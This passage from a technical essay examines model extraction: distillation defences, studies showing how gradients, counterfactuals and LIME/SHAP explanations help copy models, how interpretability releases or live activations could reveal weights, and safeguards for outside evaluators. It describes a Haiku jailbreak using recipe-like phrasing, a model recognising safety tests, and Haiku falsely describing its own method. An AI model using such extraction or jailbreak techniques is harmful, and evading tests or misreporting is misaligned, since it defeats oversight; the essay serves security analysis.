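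The defences also hurt Anthropic and some of its legitimate customers. Anthropic claims that fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests trigger the classifier, but some legitimate developers have been paying for blocked requests or have had to change their software. The company also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The three security agencies also recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, and the agencies say that distillers already test data quality to detect such countermeasures.

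A rival that finds one model too hard to copy can also switch to another. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to beat. IBTimes UK, citing anonymous sources at second hand, reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after the October changes. No one has published logs or training data to support this. By late November, Moonshot was turning to models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to use, according to a Reuters report relayed in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

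A rival can learn Claude's hidden dimension only from Claude's outputs, so Anthropic largely controls how much that costs. But several companies sell models that can write good programs, and a rival can learn that ability from whichever is cheapest to query. Anthropic's defences make Claude more expensive to copy, but the cost of learning the same ability elsewhere depends on the least protected model of similar quality.

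### What the student does not inherit

A rival that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers ends up with its own weights in its own architecture, no matter how many answers it collects. The training data doesn't reveal how the teacher's weights and architecture differ from the student's. A good student is therefore no evidence that the rival knows the teacher's hidden dimension, its number of layers or how it was trained.

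Rivals can query a model simply for help with designing their own. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build internal training infrastructure and to advance its research on model architecture. Such capable research assistance belongs in the query baseline, but the model's advice about architectures does not describe its own architecture.

Distillation also doesn't explain how the teacher works. A student that learned arithmetic from Claude's written solutions might actually add by carrying digits, even though Claude Haiku does not. The rival has the student's weights, so it can trace how the student adds, but this would not show how Claude adds.

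## Experiments on how much explanations help model extraction

A rival that distils a closed model collects the model's answers without learning how the model reached them. Some prediction services also return an explanation with each answer. Researchers have tested whether these explanations make a model easier to copy by extracting models with and without them. Nearly all the models they targeted were small image or tabular classifiers.

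### What a gradient gives away

A model's input gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input number increases. Image services can display it as a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that for the simplest models, revealing the input gradient effectively reveals the model.

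A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, for example

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3.$$

Each input has a constant effect on the output. Raising $x_1$ by one, for example, always raises the output by two. The gradient is therefore (2, −1, 3) for every input, and one query that returns it gives the attacker all three weights. A query that returns only the output gives the attacker a single number. If the attacker sends (1, 1, 1) and receives 4, infinitely many other sets of weights would have given the same answer. Finding three weights this way takes three independent queries, and in general the attacker needs about as many queries as the model has inputs. For the 784-pixel images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that means 784 queries instead of one.

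Some models convert the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, the two-outcome version of softmax. The gradient is then the weights multiplied by $f(x)(1 - f(x))$. An attacker who sees a probability of 0.8 divides the gradient by 0.16 and again recovers every weight.

Both attackers get 784 numbers. The one who receives the gradient gets them all in one reply, which helps if the service charges per query or limits the number of queries.

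### Networks with a hidden layer

A hidden layer of ReLU units makes the problem harder, because each unit switches off when its input is negative. Milli and colleagues studied networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where $x$ has $d$ entries and $h$ here counts the hidden units. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model, and its gradient is the sum of $w_i A_i$ over the active units.

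Suppose a network has two units, with $w_1 A_1 = (1, 2)$ and $w_2 A_2 = (3, -1)$. The gradient is (1, 2) when only the first unit is active and (4, 1) when both are. An attacker who finds two nearby inputs on either side of the point where the second unit becomes active can subtract the first gradient from the second and get (3, −1), which is the second unit's contribution.

To find these changes, the attacker draws a random line through the input space and repeatedly halves the segment in which the gradient changes. Each search recovers one unit except for its sign, because the attacker cannot tell whether the unit switched on or off. The attacker then uses another $2h$ outputs to determine the signs.

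The whole procedure takes on the order of $h \log h$ gradient queries, however many inputs the network has. With outputs alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has $dh + h$ weights and each reply contains one number. At $d = 784$ and $h = 100$, $h \log h$ is about 660 (using base-2 logarithms) and $dh$ is 78,400, over 100 times as large.

This notation leaves out constant factors, so these figures are not actual query counts. The bound in the proof includes a factor of five and other terms, which would raise the 660 to more than 3,300. The proof also requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, and Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to networks with another layer.

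### Gradients in practice

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler attack. They trained one copy to match the target's predictions and another to match both its predictions and gradients. Both copies had the target's architecture, and their queries came from the same pool of 10,000 images, so the comparison isolates the gradients' effect. On MNIST, copying a small convolutional network (a type that scans images for local patterns) to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction-only queries.

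The hundredfold saving is again in the number of queries rather than the amount of information they return. Ten gradients for 784-pixel images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions with a probability for each of the ten digits contain 10,000.

The saving shrank as the targets became more complex. It was about 1,000-fold for a one-layer model, 100-fold for the convolutional network, and tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It also depended on the attacker's guess about the architecture. Gradients gave a tenfold saving when the attacker trained a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, but helped very little in the reverse case.

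Gradients helped more when the attacker had no realistic images to send. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of an MNIST model with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

A more refined data-free attack trains a second network, a generator, to invent inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends partly on the target's gradient. Without explanations, the attacker estimates this by sending a slightly altered image and comparing the outputs. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) replaces the estimate with the gradient that the service returns as an explanation.

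This directly saves only one query in seven. Most of the benefit presumably comes from precision, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and one altered image gives the slope in only one direction. Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a later version of the work, the attack with gradients reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the attack without them took 20 million.

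The eightfold saving depends on a rather weak baseline. In their 2021 preprint, Miura and colleagues got 80.6% from the attack without gradients after 20 million queries, but the paper that introduced that attack had reported 88.1% for the same number. With gradients, the copy reached 90.4% after 10 million. Compared with the 88.1% result, the saving is therefore at least twofold, but it could be well below eightfold. Miura and colleagues also stopped and repeated runs in which the copy failed to learn, so a real attacker might have to spend additional queries on failed runs.

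On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both attacks in the preprint reached 92.5% after two million queries. The gradients made no difference, perhaps because the task was easy enough without them.

Services often process a gradient before showing it to users. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy versions of an image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. In the later MEGEX experiments, both methods were useful to the attacker on SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but less effective on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on how well the processed gradient preserves the signal the attacker needs. A developer therefore can't assume that a blurred or simplified explanation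 is safe, or that an exact one is always dangerous.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received a different answer. A refused applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan with an income of $34,000 instead of $30,000. The model's boundary for this applicant must lie between those two incomes. Without the explanation, an attacker would have to find it through a series of test queries.

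Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested how much counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model, using Adult, a set of American census records. The target was a small neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker knew the distribution of each attribute, such as age or occupation, but not how the attributes were related. After 1,000 queries, each answered with a prediction and one counterfactual, the attacker's copy agreed with the target about 93% of the time. A conventional attack with 8,059 queries and realistic records reached only 81%.

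That 12-point difference is a poor estimate of what the counterfactuals contributed. Each counterfactual comes with its own label, so 1,000 queries gave the attacker 2,000 training examples. Each also belongs to the opposite class from its original record, which balances the training set. A conventional attacker could have balanced its own training set by choosing which records to use.

The conventional copy also seems to have learned very little. Its accuracy was 76.06%, but about 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted the lower income would have done as well. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records, the conventional copy's fidelity rose from 71% to 85% with the same queries when the attacker tried several network designs and kept the best. A large part of the apparent advantage of counterfactuals there therefore came from how the researchers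 had trained the conventional copy.

The evidence that counterfactuals help model extraction is stronger for simple models. Oksuz and colleagues describe later attacks that recover decision trees and linear classifiers exactly. But the attack on trees relies on a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, and few real services do that.

### Training on answers and explanations together

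Two models can give the same answers using different features. One image classifier might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water around them, and they would give different answers for a ship in dry dock. An attacker with the original model's saliency maps can train a copy to reproduce them along with the answers, so that the copy relies on the same parts of the image.

Yan and others tested how much explanations help by training copies with and without them within the same overall design, which Oksuz and colleagues consider a cleaner comparison than most. The explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may be small because these datasets are easier and left little room for improvement.

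*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify objects such as molecules from the connections between their parts. Conventional copies predicted reasonably well but gave different explanations from the target. Copies trained on the explanations matched both the target's predictions and its explanations better. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack of this type raised fidelity by 11.59 points on one chemical dataset, though results varied by architecture and type of explanation. That attack also used the explanations to create extra training examples, so the gain doesn't come from matching explanations alone.

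### Separating the explanation from the attack

Explanations can also guide an attacker's choice of queries. LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods, score how much each input, such as age or income, contributed to a prediction. Oksuz and colleagues designed an attack called Autolycus that starts with a few examples of each class, alters the inputs with the highest scores, and queries the target with the altered examples. It then trains a copy on the results. For a simple classifier of breast cancer data, 100 queries were enough to produce a close copy. Autolycus did not work on images when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels, probably because a single pixel means little by itself.

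Zhao and colleagues cite Autolycus among the evidence that explanations can make extraction much more effective. But the attack's overall result doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of how it searched for queries.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested the parts of the attack separately on six tabular datasets and five types of model, 30 combinations in all, and retrained every target ten times. When they replaced SHAP's ranking of the inputs with a random choice, average fidelity hardly changed. The ranking's average effect was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. For LIME, the effect was −0.64 points, also indistinguishable from zero. The ranking helped on some targets, including two tree-based models that classified mushrooms, but hurt on others.

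LIME also reveals the edges of the ranges it divides each input into, such as an income between $25,000 and $40,000. Autolycus uses these edges to decide which values to try next. Using them raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for one model that recommended crops.

By default, however, LIME places the bin edges at the quartiles of a background dataset. They therefore depend on the data and not on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate its own. In the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped, Magara and colleagues found that the attacker's own edges worked at least as well on average as the service's. For the crop model, edges calculated from one example per crop reproduced nearly all of the 41-point gain.

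They then compared five complete attacks with the same query limit. Their own attack, CUTPURSE, adds more varied queries and a search for the boundary between classes.

| Attack | Uses the service's explanations | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, no bin edges | No | 68.8% |
| Ranking only | Yes | 69.6% |
| Autolycus, with ranking and bin edges | Yes | 76.3% |
| Random inputs, attacker's own bin edges | No | 76.8% |
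| CUTPURSE | No | 80.1% |

Autolycus beats random guessing by 7.5 points, but this advantage disappears if the attacker may calculate its own bin edges. Comparing Autolycus only with random guessing would therefore overstate how much explanations help. Magara and colleagues do not count CUTPURSE's further gain as evidence about explanations, because it comes from a better search.

This complicates the marginal leakage formula, which measures how much an explanation adds to one fixed attack. A real rival can switch to a different attack when the developer withholds the explanation. For deciding whether to disclose, it is more useful to compare the best known attack with the disclosure to the best known attack without it. Most of the studies that report large benefits from explanations did not make that comparison.

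The result comes from an attacker that had examples from the same field, saw the target's probabilities, and used the same type of model for its copy. When the attacker had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in a handwriting dataset, the service's bin edges gave 5.4 points more fidelity than the attacker's own. CUTPURSE was also 2.5 points worse than Autolycus on the two datasets that consisted entirely of categories, for which bin edges have no real meaning. The experiments tested only LIME and SHAP on tabular models, so they don't contradict Milli and colleagues' findings about gradients.

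### Explanations the attacker can build

A rival can sometimes reconstruct an explanation from the target's answers. Oksuz and colleagues call the result an attacker-derived explanation. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a model's outputs, so a rival can run them through an ordinary prediction API. A rival can also estimate a gradient by changing one input at a time and recording how the output changes. For an MNIST image, this takes 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 784 pixels. Milli and colleagues proved that their attack on two-layer networks still works with gradients estimated this way, but needs about $d$ times as many queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

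The attacker can also train a rough copy first and compute explanations on that, which requires no further queries, though the explanations may be wrong if the copy is poor. In a separate study by Yan and others, which Oksuz and colleagues review, explanations derived by the attacker gave part of the advantage that official ones did. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, also notes that attackers can use explanation techniques against models that return no explanations.

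If a rival can work out an explanation by querying the model, publishing that explanation saves it queries but reveals nothing it couldn't have learned anyway. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 queries, a published gradient for one MNIST image saves the rival about 78 cents. The same gradient helps far more if the provider limits the rival to 100 queries, because the rival could not have estimated it with so few. How much an explanation leaks beyond what the API already reveals therefore depends on how strictly the provider limits queries, just as the value of disclosing a language model's width depends on the API's settings.

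### What carries over to language models

Language models take tokens as input, and a token can't change by a small amount. A customer can brighten a pixel by 1% but can't send a word that is 1% of the way from "Dallas" to "Oakland", so neither the one-pixel-at-a-time estimate nor the halving search along a line works through an ordinary text API. The customer can still replace or delete whole words and see how the answer changes, which gives a rough measure of which words mattered. A developer that publishes word-importance scores therefore probably adds little to what customers can already learn.

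Language models do have gradients with respect to the vectors that represent tokens. A rival could not reconstruct these gradients from text queries, so releasing them would disclose more than releasing a saliency map that anyone could estimate. It is unclear how much the rival could do with them. For a model with seven billion weights and a width of 4,096, the gradient for one token contains 4,096 numbers. Recovering all the weights would take at least 1.7 million such gradients, by the counting argument that Milli and colleagues used. No one has shown a method that comes near this lower limit for a transformer.

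The image experiments offer little guidance for a model with seven billion weights. The saving from gradients had already fallen to tenfold for ResNet-18, which is roughly 600 times smaller, with about 11 million weights. The trend suggests an even smaller saving for the larger model, but Milli and colleagues tested only five network designs, which is too few to extrapolate from.

An explanation may also have less left to add. The student that Nie and colleagues trained on 2,000 written solutions had already recovered 96% of its teacher's gain in mathematics. An explanation could have improved that result only slightly, although it might have reduced the number of solutions the student needed. Explanations have more room to help when the ability is broad or the model is expensive to query.

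The biggest difference is that a gradient or a SHAP score relates a model's inputs to its output, while an attribution graph describes features inside one particular model. An attacker can compute gradients or SHAP scores for its own copy and train the copy to match the original's. A rival that reads about a "Texas" feature in Haiku must first find a matching feature in its own model before it can train against it, and the two features may play different roles.

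*Circuit Distillation* (2025) comes closest to testing whether internal information helps to copy a language model. Its method trains a small student to imitate a larger teacher's outputs and to align its own internal components with the teacher's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. These students outperformed students trained on outputs alone, which suggests that a teacher's internals contain useful training information that its outputs don't provide as readily. But the experiment was not an attack on a closed model, and the method requires access to the teacher's internals during training, which is much more than a published diagram or list of feature descriptions provides.

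A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that extracts a language model with and without interpretability outputs while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Oksuz and colleagues, who looked for new work until 2 August 2026, review 13 extraction studies, none of which attacks a language model. There is currently no direct experimental evidence on whether publishing features or attribution graphs makes a language model easier to copy.

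Researchers could run such an experiment on an open model by treating it as closed. They would give two teams equal queries and computing power, but give only one team a set of feature descriptions, attribution graphs or dictionary vectors. The other team should be allowed to use the best extraction method available and run interpretability tools on its own models. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the mistake of comparing Autolycus with random guessing.

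## Interpretability disclosures from language models compared with the query baseline

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can estimate what a disclosure would leak by checking what it reveals about the particular model, whether a rival could learn the same thing from queries and at what price, and what the disclosure would add beyond that. The developer also has to consider what the rival could do by combining this additional information with results it has already extracted.

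### A method without model data

A rival could not have learned the circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues by querying Haiku, but the method isn't a fact about Haiku. If the rival wants facts about Haiku or a copy of it, publishing the method leaks nothing beyond what querying Haiku would reveal.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's 2026 report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens shows which words an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. A small change to an activation $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ carries through the later layers and changes the final hidden vector. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how strongly each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of $a_\ell$. The researchers averaged it over text positions and 1,000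 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a_{\text{final}}}{\partial a_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's final steps gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. The word "orange" had the highest score at a range of layers.

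Applying this formula requires activations and gradients from inside the model. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute these, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Claude's API doesn't expose them, so knowing the method doesn't help a rival extract more through queries.

The method may still help the rival improve its own models. The same report describes a training technique based on the lens findings. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and the model then behaved better in the original situations, where nobody interrupted it. A rival could copy this technique without learning anything about Claude's weights. Marginal leakage is defined for a particular target model, so it leaves out this benefit, and a developer has to consider it separately.

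### Feature descriptions and attribution graphs

The report on Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues states a few facts about the model, including that its tokenizer has two special tokens that mark capitalization and one that marks a new line. A customer could probably have guessed the capitalization tokens for a few cents by checking whether "Dallas" uses one more token than "dallas".

The example texts for the features also don't expose Anthropic's training data, because they come from open-source datasets. Ameisen and colleagues had arranged the features in their graphs by layer, but Lindsey and colleagues did not, so a reader can't find the number of layers by counting rows.

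The main findings are about mechanisms. In one example, Haiku wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features there and activating one for "green" changed which final word the model was likely to choose. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

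A customer who sees only the couplet can't tell whether Haiku planned the rhyme or found it at the last moment. The customer could collect thousands of couplets and check whether the middle of each second line leads up to its ending. That might support planning, but it would not show that the plan appears at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied, so their finding does not explain how Haiku writes verse in general.

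A competitor would gain little ability from this, as with Haiku's way of adding. Training a model to follow the steps in a graph would also be risky. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the graphs describe the replacement model, so some of the indirect effects they show may not exist in Haiku.

Someone who wants to get around Haiku's restrictions might gain more. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which the user's message contained "tell me how to make" but the model supplied the word "bomb". Haiku did not identify the request as harmful until too late, partly because the phrase had activated features related to recipes. The researchers ask, without answering, whether wording that resembles a harmless type of request is generally effective at avoiding refusals. Anyone with API access can test this idea, so the report makes query access more useful even though it contains no weights.

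The Sonnet report reveals even less about the architecture. It shows depth as 25 evenly spaced points from 0 to 100 instead of layer numbers. Readers learn that the lens gives mostly meaningless results in roughly the first third of the model, and that the last few layers relate mainly to the next token. They can also infer that the model has enough layers for 25 separate readings, but this hardly narrows down its depth.

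Many of the report's results are word lists or percentages. The researchers split each concept's internal vector into the part that the lens captures, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the captured part for another concept's put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A rival learns something about how Claude makes concepts available for speech, but can't reconstruct a vector from these percentages.

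A customer can learn some of what the lens shows by querying the model. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model gave that answer, which a customer would have seen anyway. In safety tests, however, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised it was being tested. A customer could ask Sonnet whether it suspects a test, but could not check the reply. Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, which is a reason not to rely on such replies.

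### A sparse autoencoder for an open-weight model

A sparse autoencoder for a model whose weights are public reveals no secret weights. A rival can download the model, find its width in the accompanying files, compute any activation and train its own autoencoder. The query baseline is irrelevant here because the download already supplies more than any API would.

A disclosed dictionary saves a rival computing power and researchers' time. For a model with a width of 4,096, a dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 268 million numbers. Training involves some randomness, so a second team would not reproduce exactly the same numbers, but it could build a dictionary of similar quality. It would also have to label the features, and a good set of labels might save more work than the vectors.

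The example texts used to illustrate a model's features can leak information even when the weights can't. If a developer took the examples from customers' conversations, publishing them would reveal those conversations. Using open datasets, as Lindsey and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Features in an open model may also suggest what to look for in a closed model from the same developer, especially if the developer trained both on similar data. But the vectors themselves would not normally work in the closed model, because separately trained models use different internal coordinates.

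### Dictionary vectors for a closed model

A single feature vector from a closed model's main internal state reveals the model's width. Carlini and colleagues spent hundreds of dollars on API queries to measure the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and a rival that receives only text might not be able to measure it at all.

Publishing only the similarities between features would not necessarily hide the model's hidden dimension, $h$. If each similarity is the dot product of two feature vectors, the table of all similarities has rank at most $h$. With more than $h$ features and precise enough values, a rival could estimate $h$ by counting the table's large singular values, as the API attack does with logits.

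Some vectors would reveal far more than the width. The vectors of the Jacobian lens are the rows of $W J_\ell$, one for each token. At the final layer, no layers lie between the activation and $W$, so $J_\ell$ only multiplies everything by the same number. Releasing the vectors for that layer would therefore reveal $W$, apart from its scale. The vectors for earlier layers mix $W$ with the effects of the layers in between, but a rival with both sets could separate the two.

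Even ordinary feature vectors reveal something that queries can't, because they are written in the model's own internal coordinates. The API attack recovers the final layer $W$ only as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown matrix that scrambles those coordinates. A rival that has both the feature vectors and $WG$ might be able to work out $G$.

*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) combines the scrambled layer with other data to help determine whether a text was in a model's training data. An attacker with $WG$ and the logits for a text can calculate the gradient of the model's error with respect to the final layer, again up to an unknown matrix. On pretrained language models, classifiers trained on such gradients from texts whose status was known outperformed other attacks that lacked full access to the weights. Attacks with full access did better, especially when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms.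 Everything in this attack comes from queries, so it belongs to the query baseline, but it shows that a layer with no obvious use by itself can strengthen another attack.

The next example adds an interpretability disclosure. It is an invented illustration, not a published attack. Suppose a rival has extracted $\tilde{W} = WG$ through an API. The developer then publishes a set of feature vectors, along with each feature's direct effect on the logits of a few tokens. For a feature vector $v$ and token $i$, the effect is

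$$e_i = w_i \cdot v = \tilde{w}_i\, G^{-1} v,$$

where $w_i$ and $\tilde{w}_i$ are the token's rows in $W$ and $\tilde{W}$. The rival knows everything in this equation except $G^{-1}$. Each published effect is therefore one linear equation in the entries of $G^{-1}$.

The earlier model with four tokens and a width of two makes this easy to follow. The rival holds

$$\tilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and looks for} \qquad G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

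The developer reports that feature (1, 0) has direct effects of 1 and 0 on the first and second tokens, and that feature (1, 1) has direct effects of 2 and 1 on the third and fourth. This gives four equations:

$$\begin{aligned} a + c &= 1, & c &= 0, \\ (a+b) + 2(c+d) &= 2, & 2(a+b) + (c+d) &= 1. \end{aligned}$$

Their only solution is $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$. Multiplying $\tilde{W}$ by the matrix with these entries recovers the true final layer, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

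Neither source would have been enough on its own. The extracted layer is compatible with infinitely many choices of $G$. Each token's row has two unknown entries, and the published effects provide only one equation per token. For the first token, they reveal that the first entry is 1 but leave the second unknown.

For a model with a width of 4,096, $G^{-1}$ has $4{,}096^2$, or 16,777,216, unknown entries. If the developer lists 20 tokens for each feature, the rival needs at least

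$$\frac{16{,}777{,}216}{20} \approx 838{,}861$$

features. This is a lot, but the transcoder for Haiku had 30 million. Without the extracted layer, the rival would have to find all of $W$, which has about 410 million entries for a vocabulary of 100,000. The same published effects would then supply only 4% of the equations it needs.

The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the rival. It assumes that the published values are exact, whereas a real report would probably round them. It also assumes that the equations are independent, which requires the lists to cover different tokens. If every feature came with the same 20 tokens, the rival could get at most 81,920 independent equations, however many features the developer published.

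Each published effect must also include only the direct path from the feature to the logits, excluding anything that passes through later layers. The example ignores normalization, which gives the same feature a larger effect on some prompts than on others. The rival would need to know how the developer had accounted for normalization.

Even a perfect result would only let the rival determine the last 4% or so of a layer that is useless without the rest of the model. The rival could then calculate the direct effect of any published feature on any token, including tokens the developer had left out, but it could not run the model. The feature vectors would already have revealed more, since 838,861 of them contain about 3.4 billion numbers. The example matters mainly for how a developer reviews its releases. A developer that checked the feature list without considering what rivals had extracted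 through the API would not notice that the two together reveal the exact layer.

### Live activations and gradients

Live activations make the same calculation much shorter. Suppose the developer lets someone run prompts and returns both the final hidden vectors and the logits. With the hidden vectors as the columns of $H$ and the logits as the columns of $L$, the recipient knows everything in $L = WH$ except $W$. If $H$ has rank $h$, the solution is

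$$W = L H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1}.$$

This is ordinary linear regression. In the small model, the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) gave the fourth token logits of 0 and 5. If that token's row of $W$ is $(a, b)$, then $a + 2b = 0$ and $3a + b = 5$, so the row must be (2, −1). No unknown $G$ remains, because replacing $W$ with $WG$ would require different hidden vectors from the ones the recipient can see.

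For a model of width 4,096, the recipient needs 4,096 independent hidden vectors. Each position in a text provides one, so about 3,000 words of English is normally enough. If the developer returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the recipient still can't determine one common row, as in the API attack.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of regression on text classifiers. Each classifier was BERT, a public language model, followed by a small private layer that sorted texts into two or three classes. When the owner had left BERT unchanged, the attacker could compute the hidden vectors locally and needed the API only for the classifier's outputs. For these 768-dimensional vectors, at most 1,536 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on every test input.

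The attack worked less well when the owner had also fine-tuned BERT, because the attacker's hidden vectors were then only approximate. For a classifier that labeled sentences positive or negative, agreement was about 10% lower than with a conventional copying attack, but the attack took 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. The result also matters for companies that build closed products on open-weight models, since the public weights may give an attacker the hidden vectors, which are half of what the regression needs. A sparse autoencoder for the same open model would not make this attack easier.

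The regression works for any linear map whose inputs and outputs are both visible, and a transformer contains many such maps. An MLP layer, for example, multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Someone who sees the vectors before and after the first multiplication can solve for the first matrix. If the second matrix takes 11,000-dimensional inputs, solving for it requires vectors from at least 11,000 text positions. A recipient who could see the inputs and outputs of every matrix could rebuild nearly the whole model this way.

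How much activations leak depends on which ones the developer shares. If the recipient sees only the main internal state between complete layers, the nonlinear functions inside each layer prevent the recipient from recovering that layer's weights with a simple regression. The recipient could still train a substitute for each layer on its inputs and outputs, but the substitute would be approximate.

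Gradients can reveal activations even if the developer withholds them. When a model learns to predict the next token, the gradient for the entry of $W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$(P(i) - y_i)\, g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is an entry of the final hidden vector and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Suppose an incorrect token has a probability of 0.25 and its row of the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). Dividing by 0.25 gives the hidden vector (2, 1), which the recipient can then use in the regression.

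*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar warning about interfaces that return the product of a weight and its input activation. If the product is 0.6 and the recipient knows that the activation is 0.3, the weight must be 2. The paper concludes that a ban on sharing weights would not be enough to prevent reconstruction. Nor would a ban always be needed, since sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk.

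### Safeguards for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour are the people most likely to receive live activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. With only query access, the auditor can collect conversations and look for signs of this, but activations also let the auditor check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones after they have stated their views. If it doesn't, this is stronger evidence than the conversations alone that the model will not pander to users.

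*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, logits and certain activations, and white-box access adds full access to activations and gradients. Charnock et al. consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but associate white-box access with the most significant security risks.

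Their access levels don't closely match the risk of reconstruction. An evaluator with logits and final-layer activations can recover $W$ exactly, and grey-box access may include both. They correctly warn that grey-box evaluators could use log-probabilities to find a model's hidden dimension. But some ordinary customers can also request log-probabilities, so giving them to evaluators adds little risk unless the public API withholds them.

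Charnock and colleagues write that white-box access could allow evaluators to recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even weights, and they cite an earlier study for each. The cited studies support a narrower claim. Milli and colleagues recovered small networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini and colleagues recovered a final layer through ordinary APIs, up to an unknown matrix. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, cited for the recovery of weights, solved only for a small classification layer on top of a public model. None of the three reconstructed a whole language model from its activations. Developers still have good reason to worry about an interface that exposes the inputs and outputs of every matrix, because enough of these pairs would allow someone to solve for the matrix.

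Both groups recommend technical, physical and legal safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest auditors could run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could first develop tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer would then run them on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

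The legal safeguards include confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Charnock and colleagues are more worried about evaluators who work for several developers and might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and access to only the information each person needs.

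They also mention secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that process data without exposing it, and cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done correctly. These tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models. Charnock and colleagues still think developers can likely manage the security risks. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, and describe designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface as an open problem.

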